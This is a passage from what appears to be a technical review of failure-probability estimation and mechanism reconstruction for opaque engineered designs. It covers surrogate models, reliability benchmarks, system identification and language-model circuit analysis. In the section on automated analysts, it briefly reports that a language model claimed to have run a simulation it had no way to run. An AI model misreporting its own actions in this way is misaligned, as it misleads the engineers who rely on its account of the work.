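The formulas are short when there is only one run. Suppose that before any run the analyst expects the amplifier's margin to be 2 decibels at any temperature, with a standard deviation of 1, and that margins 10 °C apart have a correlation of 0.9. She then runs the simulation at 80 °C and gets a margin of 0.5 decibels. At any other temperature,

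predicted margin = 2 + r × (0.5 − 2)

standard deviation = √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between that temperature and 80 °C. At 80 °C itself r is 1, so the prediction equals the result of the run and the standard deviation is zero. Far away r is close to 0, and the prediction returns to the 2 decibels she began with. With more runs the same calculation uses a matrix of correlations between them. In practice the analyst doesn't know the trend or the correlations in advance, so the software estimates them from the same few runs.

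Polynomial chaos, which is unrelated to chaotic systems, writes the output as a weighted sum of polynomials in the inputs, chosen so that under the input distribution they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The analyst finds the weights by regression on the runs, usually with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. The output's variance is then the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the constant. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal inputs and the fit is 3 + 2X₁ + X₁X₂, the variance is 4 + 1 = 5. X₁ has a first-order index of 4/5 and a total index of 1, and X₂ has a total index of 1/5. A reviewer who fits such an expansion gets the variance-based indices without more runs.

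Polynomial chaos doesn't provide a standard deviation for its predictions, so analysts instead refit the polynomial many times on random resamples of the runs and count how many fits classify a point as safe and how many as failed. They also have to limit the number of terms. In the ETH benchmark, each term could combine at most two inputs, so no single term could represent a failure that required three at once.

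A hybrid called PC-Kriging uses a polynomial for the overall trend and Kriging for the local corrections. It keeps Kriging's standard deviation.

### Choosing each run

Active learning means fitting the surrogate again after each run and using it to choose the next one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the design at a small number of well-spread inputs, usually a few tens.
2. Fit a surrogate to all the runs so far.
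3. Estimate p by sampling the surrogate.
4. Stop if the estimate satisfies a stopping rule.
5. Otherwise, run the design at the point where the result would help most, and return to step 2.

For step 1, analysts often use Latin hypercube sampling. It cuts each input's range into slices of equal probability and places one point in every slice.

Step 5 needs a learning function, which scores the candidate points. The most widely used is the deviation number U, from a 2011 method that couples Kriging with Monte Carlo simulation:

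U(x) = |predicted margin at x| / standard deviation at x

If the prediction's error is normally distributed, the chance that the surrogate has put x on the wrong side of the boundary is Φ(−U), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When U is 0.5 this chance is 31%, and when U is 2 it is 2.3%. The next run goes to the candidate with the smallest U. For the amplifier after its one run at 80 °C, the scores are:

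| Temperature | Correlation with 80 °C | Predicted margin (dB) | Standard deviation (dB) | U | Chance of the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 1.49 | 6.8% |
| 100 °C | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 8.9% |
| 110 °C | 0.39 | 1.42 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 6.2% |

Of the three, the next run should be at 100 °C. The prediction at 90 °C is closer to failure but much more certain, and the predicted margin at 110 °C is larger. U can be small because the predicted margin is near zero or because the uncertainty is large, so the rule both refines the known boundary and explores uncertain regions.

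The 2011 method stops when every candidate has a U above 2, so that none has more than a 2.3% chance of being on the wrong side. Moustapha and colleagues report that this is very conservative and adds runs that change nothing. Their own rules use the reliability index β, the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the upper tail of a normal distribution has probability p. A β of 3 means about one failure in 740, and a β of 4.75 about one in a million. One rule computes β twice, with the surrogate shifted two standard deviations towards safety and then towards failure, and stops when the two values differ by less than 1% three times in a row. Another stops when β changes by less than 0.5% in three successive rounds. A combined rule requires both conditions in two successive rounds.

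An estimate can also settle down because the surrogate has missed a failure region altogether. Moustapha and colleagues note that stability rules are prone to stopping too early, especially when the initial surrogate is very inaccurate. The 2.3% depends on a similar condition, because it is a probability under the Gaussian process model. (What anyone can prove about such estimates depends on further assumptions about g, which come later.)

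### Subset simulation

Step 3 is harder when failures are rare. If p is one in a million, a pool of 100,000 random points has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. The estimate would then be zero, and if the same pool supplied the candidates for step 5, no run would land in the failure region.

Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. An event with a probability of one in a million can be reached in six steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the one before. The analyst draws 1,000 random inputs and keeps the 100 with the smallest margins. The largest margin among these becomes the first threshold. From each of the 100 points she starts a random walk that proposes small moves, rejects any that would raise the margin above the threshold, and accepts the others at a rate that preserves the input distribution. This gives 1,000 points below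 the first threshold. She keeps the tenth with the smallest margins, lowers the threshold to match, and repeats until at least a tenth of the points are failures. The estimate of p is the product of the fractions kept at each step and the final fraction of failures.

Six levels of 1,000 points take about 6,000 evaluations, compared with 100 million for Monte Carlo simulation at the same failure probability and a 10% error. At three minutes per simulation, 6,000 evaluations would take twelve and a half days. Surrogate evaluations take so little time that Moustapha and colleagues recommend what they call overkill settings, drawing 100,000 points at each level and keeping a quarter of them. Reaching a failure probability of one in a million then takes ten levels and about a million evaluations, and almost all the remaining error comes from the surrogate rather than the sampling.

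The random walks find the failure region by following the margin as it shrinks, so they can miss it if the margin shrinks faster in a direction where failure is rare. A problem that TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, set in a 2019 challenge misleads any method that follows the margin in this way. According to *Reliability problems*, TNO's documentation of the test functions, the problem has two independent standard normal inputs and a failure probability of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. As X₂ rises, the margin falls quickly to 0.3 and then flattens out, so failure in that direction requires X₂ above 5. As X₁ rises, the margin barely moves until X₁ reaches 3.5, then drops steeply to zero at 4. More than 99% of failures come from X₁, but the early thresholds lead towards X₂. When the threshold reaches 0.3, only about one point in 210 lies on the X₁ side. A level of 1,000 points would keep about five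 of them, few enough to lose by chance, while a level of 100,000 would keep about 470.

### The ETH benchmark

Each of Moustapha and colleagues' 39 strategies combined a surrogate (Kriging, PC-Kriging or polynomial chaos), a way of estimating p, a learning function and a stopping rule. The 20 problems had between 2 and 100 inputs and failure probabilities from 3% down to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The team repeated each analysis 15 times with different initial runs, or 10 times for the problem with 100 inputs. Each strategy began with ten runs or two per input, whichever was more, and could then add at most 100 runs plus ten per input.

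Eighteen of the problems were formulas. The other two used a structural simulation of a 172-bar electricity transmission tower under random wind and cable loads, with slight variations in its stiffness and cross-sections. In one of these, the tower fails if its tip moves more than 7 centimetres, which happens about once in 1,700 draws. That problem has 11 inputs, so the cap was 232 runs. Estimating its p to within 10% by Monte Carlo simulation would have taken more than 170,000 runs.

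The most accurate strategy overall combined PC-Kriging, subset simulation, the U function and the combined stopping rule. A related strategy, with a different learning function and the stability rule, needed the fewest runs overall. In 69% of repeats it took less than twice as many runs as the most efficient strategy on that problem, and in 88% less than five times as many. No strategy was best on every problem. Plain Kriging, the most popular surrogate in the literature, performed noticeably worse on problems with 20 or more inputs, partly because its standard deviation hardly shrinks on those problems as runs are added.

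The best evidence for surrogates in Moustapha and colleagues' benchmark is the comparison with subset simulation and importance sampling (which draws from a distribution shifted towards failure and reweights the results), both run directly on the original functions. These two methods used the most runs and were still less accurate than more than half of the surrogate strategies, because an analyst can evaluate far more samples with a surrogate.

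These rankings use errors in β, which look smaller than the corresponding errors in p. On most problems the median error was below 1%. At a β of 4.81 (a p of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷), a 1% error in β changes p by about 27%. A 5% error, the largest allowed in the ranking by number of runs, changes p by a factor of about three. A hazard analysis that sorts failures into powers of ten can easily tolerate the 1% error and can usually tolerate the 5% error.

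Almost all the methods did worse when β was above 3.5, which is a failure probability below about one in 4,300. Many safety requirements fall in this range. Monte Carlo simulation on a surrogate was affected most, because the benchmark limited it to ten million samples.

### The hardest problems

Moustapha and colleagues explain two of the three worst median results. One comes from a problem with only two inputs, both standard normal, that fails when the product X₁X₂ is above 12.5 or below −12.5. The failure region has four separate pieces, one in each quadrant, and the total failure probability is 7.83 × 10⁻⁷. At the failure points closest to the origin, both inputs are about 3.5 standard deviations from their means. The four pieces are equally probable, so a surrogate that found only one would underestimate the failure probability by a factor of four, and its own error estimate might not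 reveal the other three.

The other has 100 inputs and fails when

X₁ > 0.1 × (X₂² + X₃² + … + X₁₀₀²) − 4.5

If every input is at its mean of zero, the right-hand side is −4.5 and the design fails. The failure probability is only 3.77 × 10⁻⁴ because the 99 squares add up to about 99 in a typical draw, and draws almost never come close to the mean in every input at once. The benchmark's version of importance sampling, which is centred on the single most likely failure point, can't handle this shape or the four corners.

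Moustapha and colleagues point out that the estimation algorithms failed even when they ran on the original functions, Monte Carlo simulation on three problems and importance sampling on four, including both of the problems above. They conclude that the surrogate was never the main reason a strategy failed. This fits the evidence, but the benchmark uses problems typical of papers on active learning. It leaves out problems with hundreds of inputs, which they say need special treatment, so it doesn't cover a review that treats each tile of an 18×18 layout as a separate input.

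It also doesn't contain anything like the hidden pair, which fails only when X₂ and X₃ both exceed 0.99. With three inputs, the winning strategy would start with ten runs, and the chance that any of them hits the dangerous corner is about one in a thousand. If they all miss, every run returns exactly X₁, and the surrogate fits a straight line with no visible effect from X₂ or X₃ and almost no uncertainty. U is smallest where X₁ is close to the failure threshold of 1, so the new runs go there, and nearly all of them return safe results. The estimate of p stays at zero. Subset simulation can draw 100,000 points a level from this surrogate without finding the corner, because the surrogate predicts no failures there.

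One argument for surrogates is that physical responses are usually smooth, and that failure without warning is an artificial case. This is often true of steel towers. Whether it is true of an optimiser's layout depends on the particular design, and a good benchmark score is not enough to establish it.

### A blind test

TNO's challenge hid its test functions behind a server, whereas the people running the benchmark in *Active learning for structural reliability* knew theirs. Participants submitted sets of inputs and the server returned the outputs, which put them in the position of a reviewer with an opaque design. Of the 27 problems, 16 had a single failure condition and 11 combined several.

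Nine research groups took part. The ETH group entered its winning combination, which, by Moustapha and colleagues' own reading of the results, was both the most accurate and the most efficient on 24 of the 27 problems. The Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019's *Results* page plots the submitted reliability indices against the reference solutions, but it keeps the participants anonymous and gives no numerical measure of how far the submissions scattered.

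Even the reference solutions need checking. The ETH benchmark reused eleven of TNO's problems, and for nine of them the two published values of p agree to within about 12%. For a problem with five inputs, *Reliability problems* gives 7.52 × 10⁻³ and the ETH paper gives 7.69 × 10⁻⁴, a tenfold difference. For a problem with two inputs, *Reliability problems* gives 1.80 × 10⁻⁴ and the ETH paper gives 3.20 × 10⁻³. Integrating the formula that TNO prints for the two-input problem gives about 3.2 × 10⁻³, which supports the ETH value. These discrepancies arose with functions short enough to write on one line, and a reviewer of an opaque design would have no formula to check against.

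### The NASA and DNV challenge

The TNO problems specified the input distribution. In 2025, NASA and DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, set a harder task in which entrants had to work out part of the distribution themselves.

Könecke, Schneider and Hanss (2025) describe the rules in *Sampling-Based Possibility Theory for Engineering Analysis Under Uncertainty*. The system is a black-box simulation that takes eight inputs between 0 and 1 and a random seed, and returns six outputs over 60 time steps. Three of the inputs are controls that the designer sets. Two vary randomly between runs with an unknown distribution, and the other three are constants with unknown values. Every team received 100 recorded runs at one baseline setting of the controls and could request up to ten more sets of 100 at settings of its choice. Teams could also run the simulation themselves.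 They had to identify the unknown inputs, predict the range of each output, and find controls that kept the failure probability below one in 1,000 and then below one in 10,000.

Könecke and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart, used a cautious method that keeps every explanation the data do not rule out. Evaluating one setting of the controls this way took more than 100 days of processor time, so they evaluated eleven settings and fitted a Gaussian process to interpolate between them. The lowest failure probability they could reach was 2.87%, far above both limits, so they submitted a design for a 5% limit instead.

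Rocchetta, Nespoli and colleagues (2025), in *An Integrated Uncertainty Quantification and Optimization for solving the 2025 NASA-DNV Challenge*, tried three ways of modelling the unknown inputs. Their surrogate was a neural network trained on a million simulated runs. Its normalised error was 5% for the system's performance and 12% for the hardest of the three failure margins, compared with 30% and 50% for a linear fit. By changing one input at a time, they also found that every output is zero when one of the random inputs is zero, whatever the other inputs are, and that the outputs stop varying when the other random input is zero.

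The teams recovered some constants much better than others. The strictest useful filter that Rocchetta and colleagues applied narrowed the first constant to between 0.22 and 0.38 and the second to between 0.48 and 0.64, but left the third anywhere from 0.01 to 0.63. The two teams' best guesses were 0.30 and 0.33 for the first constant, and 0.03 and 0.38 for the third.

They disagreed more seriously about how large the outputs can get. Three of the six outputs cause a failure if they exceed a threshold. The table gives the upper end of the range that each model predicts for 99.9% of cases at the baseline setting:

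| | Output 4 | Output 5 | Output 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure threshold | 2,750 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Könecke and colleagues | 3,712 | 1,755 | 1,591 |
| Rocchetta and colleagues, fitted beta distributions | 1,660 | 1,084 | 542 |
| Rocchetta and colleagues, nearest neighbours | 1,056 | 519 | 441 |
| Rocchetta and colleagues, nested data sets | 739 | 533 | 284 |

Two of the three outputs can cross their thresholds in the Stuttgart analysis, but none does in any of the other team's three models. The difference comes partly from the Stuttgart team's choice of a cautious method and partly from each team requesting its own extra data. A reviewer who commissioned only one of these studies would get either a warning or a clean result, depending on the team. The failure boundary is the same in both studies, but the teams disagree about which inputs the system will meet.

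At the control setting that Rocchetta and colleagues judged most reliable, the data set of 100 runs contained no failures, but that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability as high as 3.6%. The observed average performance also sometimes fell outside the range their calibrated model had predicted.

### Rarer failures and automated analysts

Some components have to be much more reliable than anything in that challenge. Memory chips contain millions of identical cells, so each cell's failure probability must be only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke, 2026) calculates that Monte Carlo simulation needs about a billion samples to estimate a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ with a 10% error. At three minutes per sample, this would take 5,700 years.

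Buckingham and colleagues search for the design with the lowest failure probability when manufacturing errors perturb it at random. They use a Gaussian process as a surrogate for the slow simulation and estimate the tiny probabilities by importance sampling on the surrogate. Earlier methods explored the whole failure boundary evenly, but theirs concentrates simulation runs on the parts closest to a promising design, since manufacturing errors are unlikely to carry the product to the rest. They report better results than existing methods at both ordinary and extreme failure probabilities. A reviewer instead has one finished design and wants to know its failure probability. She could also ignore distant parts of the boundary, provided she trusts the distribution of manufacturing errors far out in its tails.

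Other researchers are automating the analyst's part of the work. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language models divide up a reliability study. One extracts the inputs and the failure condition from a plain-English description, another chooses a method, and a third writes the code. An ordinary program runs the code, so no language model produces the numbers, and a further model explains the result. The engineer can correct the choices along the way.

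The system completed all 20 of the team's test problems, with a median error in p of 3.8%. When the team asked one of these language models to answer the same problems directly, the median error was 76.6%. In one case the model wrote that it had run a simulation, although it had no way to run one.

The full system's two largest errors both underestimated the probability of failure. It estimated 0.12% for a bridge girder when the reference value was 2.3%, and about an eighth of the reference value for an offshore platform. In both cases it had chosen the first-order reliability method, which replaces the failure boundary with a flat surface at the most likely failure point. The system offers to refine such an estimate afterwards, but Jeon and colleagues designed it for engineers without training in reliability, who may not know when to accept.

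All of these problems included a formula for the failure condition. An opaque design has no such formula, so the agents would have to call its simulation and fit a surrogate, and the system does not yet do either.

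## The case for reconstructing the mechanism

Suppose a surrogate shows that the radar amplifier fails above 90 °C when its antenna is badly mismatched. The reviewer knows when the amplifier fails but not how heat and mismatch cause the failure, so she can only guess whether a better heat sink or a shutdown circuit would prevent it. People who want to reconstruct the mechanism argue that a hazard analysis needs a model with parts an analyst can reason about, such as a thermal resistance, an equation of motion or a diagram of operating modes.

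The main argument for reconstructing the mechanism is that it lets an analyst reason about conditions nobody tested. A fitted response covers only the inputs someone chose to vary. With a model made of parts, an analyst can weaken or remove a part and work out what follows, which is how people build fault trees and fill in FMEA worksheets. Knowing the mechanism can also reveal that two safeguards depend on the same piece of metal, even if they looked independent in every test.

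Lalanne and Miller give a physical reason to expect such models to exist. They write that an accurate simulation of an optical device may have billions of unknowns, but the behaviour of many practical systems depends on only a few underlying parameters. Reliability engineers can reply that somebody has to fit those parameters to data too, and that people may trust a readable model more than they should.

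### Transfer functions

A transfer function gives the size and timing of a system's response to small variations in an input, at every frequency. Engineers measure one as follows:

1. Hold the system at a steady operating point.
2. Vary the input slightly, either as a sine wave at one frequency after another or as a random signal that contains many frequencies at once.
3. At each frequency, divide the size of the output's variation by the size of the input's, and measure the lag between them.
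4. Fit a ratio of two polynomials to these measurements, and work back from its coefficients to physical quantities.
5. Compare the model's predictions with the response to a fresh input signal.

To study how the amplifier heats up, the reviewer could vary the power that the chip dissipates and record its temperature. Suppose that slow variations change the temperature by 10 °C per watt. Faster ones have less effect, and when each cycle lasts 31 seconds the change is 7.1 °C per watt and lags by an eighth of a cycle. These measurements fit

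G(s) = R / (1 + RCs)

where s represents frequency, R is a thermal resistance of 10 °C per watt and C is a heat capacity of 0.5 joules per °C.

An analyst can now ask what happens if the heat sink works loose and R doubles. At a steady 3 watts, the chip has been running 30 °C above its surroundings. It will now heat towards 60 °C above them, passing 50 °C above them after about 11 seconds, so a cut-out that takes 30 seconds to respond would act too late. None of the recordings included a loose heat sink, and a surrogate fitted to them would have no input to represent one. The prediction depends on the analyst's judgement that R describes the heat sink and that C stays the same when it comes loose, and the recordings establish neither.

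A transfer function also covers only behaviour that the input excites and the output registers. Suppose the design contained an internal quantity that doubled every 0.7 seconds but had no effect on the measured output. Its factor, s − 1, would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel:

(s − 1) / ((s − 1)(s + 2)) = 1 / (s + 2)

When a zero cancels an unstable pole, the system looks stable from the outside, although one of its internal states is growing without limit. Even without a cancellation, many internal arrangements can share one transfer function, just as many pixelated layouts respond almost identically at their ports.

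### Sparse regression

Transfer functions assume that doubling a small input doubles the response, and large movements usually break this rule. Sparse regression looks for the full equations of motion instead. It relies on the fact that the equations of physics tend to have few terms:

1. Record every quantity that describes the system's state, at short intervals.
2. Estimate how fast each one is changing.
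3. Build a table with one column for each term that might appear in the equations, such as x, x², xy or sin x.
4. Regress the rates of change on the columns, delete the terms with small coefficients, and refit until the list of surviving terms stops changing.
5. Solve the resulting equations from a new starting point and compare the solution with a fresh recording.

For a weight on a rigid rod one metre long, with some friction, the method should keep two terms out of perhaps a dozen:

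rate of change of ω = −9.8 sin θ − 0.3ω

Here θ is the angle from vertical in radians and ω is its rate of change. If the recorded swings stay within 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, θ and sin θ never differ by more than 0.17%. Ordinary sensor noise hides a difference that small, so the regression may well keep θ in place of sin θ. Both equations fit the recorded swings, but they predict different behavior for larger ones. With θ, the force pulling the rod back keeps growing with the angle, so the rod always returns, whereas with sin θ a hard enough push sends it over the top.

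A hazard analyst who trusted the wrong equation would rule out the worst accident. The engineer can avoid this by recording larger swings, if that is safe, or by knowing from physics that the gravity term is a sine. The method also needs measurements of every relevant quantity, and the reviewer of an opaque design may not know which quantities matter.

### Automata learning

Some devices switch between distinct modes, such as idle, running and locked out. Automata learning recovers a state machine, which is a diagram of the modes with arrows showing how each input moves the device from one mode to another and what output it gives on the way. In the active version, a program chooses the inputs:

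1. Reset the device, enter a short sequence of inputs and record the outputs. Repeat with other sequences.
2. Assign two sequences to the same state if every follow-up tried after them gives the same outputs.
3. Draw the state machine that these groups imply.
4. Test the machine against the device on further sequences, a step called conformance testing. If they disagree, use the disagreement to split a state, and return to step 2.

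If pressing "start" on a medical pump runs the motor after one sequence of events and sounds an alarm after another, the two sequences lead to different states. Once the state diagram is complete, the analyst can search it for any path that ends with the motor running and the pump's door open. Each path lists events that together cause the hazard, so it is a good starting point for a minimal cut set.

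*Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a passive version for cyber-physical systems, which are computer-controlled machines. The method learns a state machine from recorded runs and scores it by the percentage of held-back runs it reproduces. If the score is below a threshold set by the user, the method generates more data and starts again. According to the paper, a state machine learned from runs that cover only part of the system's behaviour may deviate from the real system. The check could miss such a deviation because the same random procedure generates both the learning runs and the test runs. A mode too rare to appear in the learning runs will probably be missing from the test runs too, so the state machine could score 100% without it.

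### Hidden states

Conformance testing is standard in automata learning, according to *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), but it can only rule out extra states up to a number that the tester assumes in advance. The number of tests grows exponentially with that assumption. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) derives an upper bound for one method that contains the factor

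(number of inputs)^(e + 1)

where e plays much the same role as the number of extra states.

A simple example shows that a tester can need this many tests, which the upper bound alone does not prove. Suppose a device has ten keys, every key makes the same beep, and one secret sequence of six keys opens a valve. The device has six states, one for each number of correct keys entered so far, from none to five. A program that has not found the sequence has identified only one state and would need to rule out five more. With ten inputs and e = 5, the factor is 10⁶, which is the number of possible six-key sequences. Any untried sequence could be the secret one, so ruling out a secret sequence requires trying all one million. After half a million different attempts, the chance of having missed it is 50%.

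At one attempt a second, a million attempts take about twelve days. At one a millisecond they take 17 minutes, but trying every ten-key sequence at that speed takes 116 days, and trying every twelve-key sequence takes 32 years. If the device accepts the correct six keys anywhere in a stream of key presses, the tester can overlap the sequences and cover them all in about a million presses instead of six million, but adding a key to the secret still multiplies the number of presses by about ten.

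A controller may fail only after a particular series of faults, restarts and commands, and a state machine learned from ordinary use would omit that series. The reviewer can instead open the device and look for the states. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of research on reverse-engineering hardware, analysts find a chip's control logic by looking for loops in the wiring, because each new state depends on the one before. It remains hard to work out the chip's algorithm from the modules they find, and researchers rarely address how to combine the results of the separate steps.

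### The evolved tone discriminator

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and wiring can be reset by writing to its memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the task, which was to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. The circuit could use only a 10×10 corner of the chip's cells, with no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts within 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 0.1 or 1 millisecond, so many people thought the task impossible. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations of 50 candidates each, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

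Thompson could map the circuit's behaviour quite easily. The output was steady at one voltage for input frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at the other for those below 1.6 kHz, and it flickered between the two voltages at frequencies in between. Heating or cooling the chip shifted this intermediate range. The circuit worked over the 10 °C span of temperatures it was exposed to during evolution, and began to make brief errors on the original tones at 43.0 °C and 23.5 °C.

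Explaining the behaviour was harder. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and kept the change if the circuit worked as well as before. Some cells had effects too small to detect one at a time, but fixing several of them noticeably worsened the circuit's performance, so he had to watch the oscilloscope himself for minutes at a time.

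The search left 32 working cells. A reviewer working only from the wiring diagram would have deleted several of them because they had no connected path to influence the output, but holding them constant made the circuit worse. One cell's logic output went nowhere, yet holding that output constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells might act on their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

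Thompson and his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell later analysed the circuit. This was difficult because test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA, as Layzell (1998) noted in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*. They routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time, but this sometimes changed the behaviour they wanted to observe or stopped the circuit from working. They also monitored its power consumption, simulated it, rebuilt it from separate chips, and searched the evolutionary record for the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all.

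They found that the circuit responds to the length of each high pulse in the input and settles its output within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. The circuit seems inactive during the pulse. Every feedback loop they could observe was still, power consumption fell to its resting level, and a detector they built on the chip for very short signals found none. When the pulse ends, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the pulse's length. The other parts convert the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output.

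The timing of the signals between these parts is critical, and the unconnected cells lie beside or on the signal paths. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays on those paths in simulation, the results resembled the effects of interfering with the cells. They never established how the oscillating part retains the length of the pulse, and could only guess that some tiny unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit reproduced the complete behaviour.

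Even so, they could answer one safety question. An evolved circuit might work for hours and then suddenly behave erratically because of its internal dynamics, and the brief tests during evolution would not reveal this. But every high pulse forces this circuit back to the same fixed logic values, so they concluded that such long-term faults are very unlikely. This is good evidence that a partial understanding of the mechanism can rule out a hazard that short tests cannot.

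The conclusion does not hold for every hazard. The circuit worked less well on a second, nominally identical chip, and the part nobody could explain is also the part that depends on the chip's physical details. Thompson and Layzell could not predict from their model how ageing would affect the circuit.

### A processor with a known answer

Complete access to a device does not guarantee an explanation of how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers fully understand this chip, so Jonas and Kording could check their findings against the right answer. They used a simulation that another team had built from photographs of the silicon, and could observe and alter all 3,510 reconstructed switching transistors. They studied the processor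 while it started up three video games.

In one experiment they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. All three games did so for 1,565 transistors, and none did for 1,560. Another 186 transistors each stopped exactly one game. These transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that any program may use, so the result doesn't show that the chip has transistors specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

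The result resembles the tile-by-tile FMEA of the pixelated layout, whose function column is empty. It identifies 1,560 single faults that stop every game but does not show which transistors form an adder.

Other methods gave results that were partly true and hard to interpret. Some transistors switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them controlled it directly. One method tested whether activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. It correctly showed that the decoders affect the status bits, but for one game it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, on the other registers. When Jonas and Kording compressed all the activity into six signals, some of the signals matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. None of these results explained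 how the processor fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

The experiment is weaker evidence against system identification than it may appear. Jonas and Kording did not choose the processor's programs with the aim of separating one operation from another, whereas most identification work begins by choosing the excitation. They say that controlling the exact code would have made the results more meaningful, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. The second remark suggests that an analyst needs both data and hypotheses about what the parts might be.

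### Explaining optical designs

Photonics researchers, who design devices that guide light, have the same problem with optimised layouts. Lalanne and Miller argue that understanding leads to better devices, and they illustrate what they mean by understanding with a cavity that traps light in a slab patterned with holes. Shifting the two holes at the ends of the cavity made it trap light ten times more effectively. The first explanation was that the shift made the edges of the trapped light less abrupt. Lalanne and Miller object that this is true of every good cavity, so it does not identify a cause. Another analysis traced the gain to two effects. Light travels about half as fast along the altered cavity, and the shifted holes reduce leakage where the light meets the mirrors. Designers can use both effects in cavities of other shapes.

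Lalanne and Miller's most recent example directly compares design based on understanding with optimisation. The task was to design a surface for augmented-reality glasses that scatters one colour strongly and lets other light through. An optimised pixel layout worked for light arriving within 12 degrees of a central direction. A design based on known physics, with only two adjustable parameters, worked within 45 degrees but scattered more of the other light and scored worse on the optimiser's own measure. Because the researchers understood where the unwanted scattering came from, they could add a thin coating to suppress it, and the result was better on every measure. Lalanne and Miller chose these cases to support their argument, and the cases concern performance, not safety.

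Pira, Antony and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Photonic Chip Design via Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques*, tried to explain automatically why some versions of a multiplexer, a component that combines light from two channels, work over a wider range of wavelengths than others. They generated 329 versions and trained a neural network to separate the best third from the worst third. Then they applied LIME, which hides patches of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the network's output. The patches that mattered most suggested that gaps and small features are associated with a narrow range of wavelengths.

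LIME explains the neural network, which could have picked up a pattern with no physical importance. Pira and colleagues therefore tested the idea in electromagnetic simulations, which showed more light leaking through the gaps of the poor devices. When they filled in some of the gaps in one device by hand, its ranges rose from 84 and 76 nanometres to more than 200, although it lost more light at the main wavelength. When they restarted the optimiser from a simple V shape without gaps, all 20 devices exceeded 200 nanometres in both channels, compared with 7 of the original 329. These results support the explanation, but the V shape also led the optimiser to a different family of layouts, so the gaps may not account for the whole improvement.

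### A language model as circuit reader

Jonas and Kording lacked hypotheses about the parts, and language models trained on electronics textbooks can supply many. Zhou and Sengupta gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 pixelated layouts as text and asked it to describe each one as an equivalent circuit of ordinary components such as capacitors and transmission lines. The model had no calculator, simulator or other tools. The prompt included a table of measured properties for simple shapes, such as a one-tile gap or two tiles touching at a corner.

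The 22 test layouts comprised eight from a genetic algorithm, five random fills, one straight line and eight hand-drawn loops. The model described the connections correctly in all 22, except that it missed one isolated tile. Zhou and Sengupta also measured the distance between the predicted and simulated reflection at one port, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the largest possible error). The average was 0.30 for the genetic algorithm's layouts and 0.15 for the random fills. Guessing 50 ohms at every frequency gave an average of 0.76 for the genetic algorithm's layouts.

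The model predicted features at frequencies about 16% too low on the genetic algorithm's layouts. It would place an 80 GHz resonance at about 67 GHz, so a reviewer looking for overheating near a resonance would examine the wrong frequencies. The model also estimated each layout's design frequency. Its estimates were within 15% for all three 80 GHz designs but ranged from 55 to 90 GHz for the five 40 GHz designs. Most of the error came from the circuits it proposed, not its arithmetic.

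Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven layouts that had missed their specifications. The model could change at most twelve tiles and received up to five electromagnetic simulations of its edits. All seven layouts improved, and five met their specifications. The first edits, made before any feedback on them, improved all seven and brought two within specification. In one layout, the model identified a block of metal as a capacitor plate connected only to ground. It changed two tiles to connect the plate to the signal path instead and predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels; the simulated loss was 0.46 decibels.

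This example is close to what a hazard analyst wants, since it assigns a function to a block of tiles and makes a prediction that can be tested in simulation. The model correctly predicted whether the loss would rise or fall for 21 of 26 edits. Its loss predictions were accurate at 40 GHz, but at 80 GHz they averaged about three-quarters of the simulated loss, an underestimate that would make an amplifier look cooler than it is.

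Zhou and Sengupta conclude that language models can reason about these layouts and break them down into functional circuits, which they call a first step beyond treating the layouts as black boxes. They do not claim to have found the limits of this ability. They tested one model, mostly with single runs, on layouts for one manufacturing process, all in simulation. They also did not compare the repairs with a simple search that uses five simulations on random edits, so some of the success may reflect how easy the layouts were to improve.

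Repairing a missed specification is also a different task from finding a hazard. The prompt for each repair included the specification and simulation results for the failing layout, so the failure had already been identified. The specifications covered loss and reflection over a band 2 to 6 GHz wide, and did not mention heat, a damaged antenna or errors in tile size. A hazard analyst has to find the dangerous conditions before there is a failing case to repair. She could use an equivalent circuit to propose such conditions and then simulate them, but Zhou and Sengupta did not try this.

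### Agents that audit digital chips

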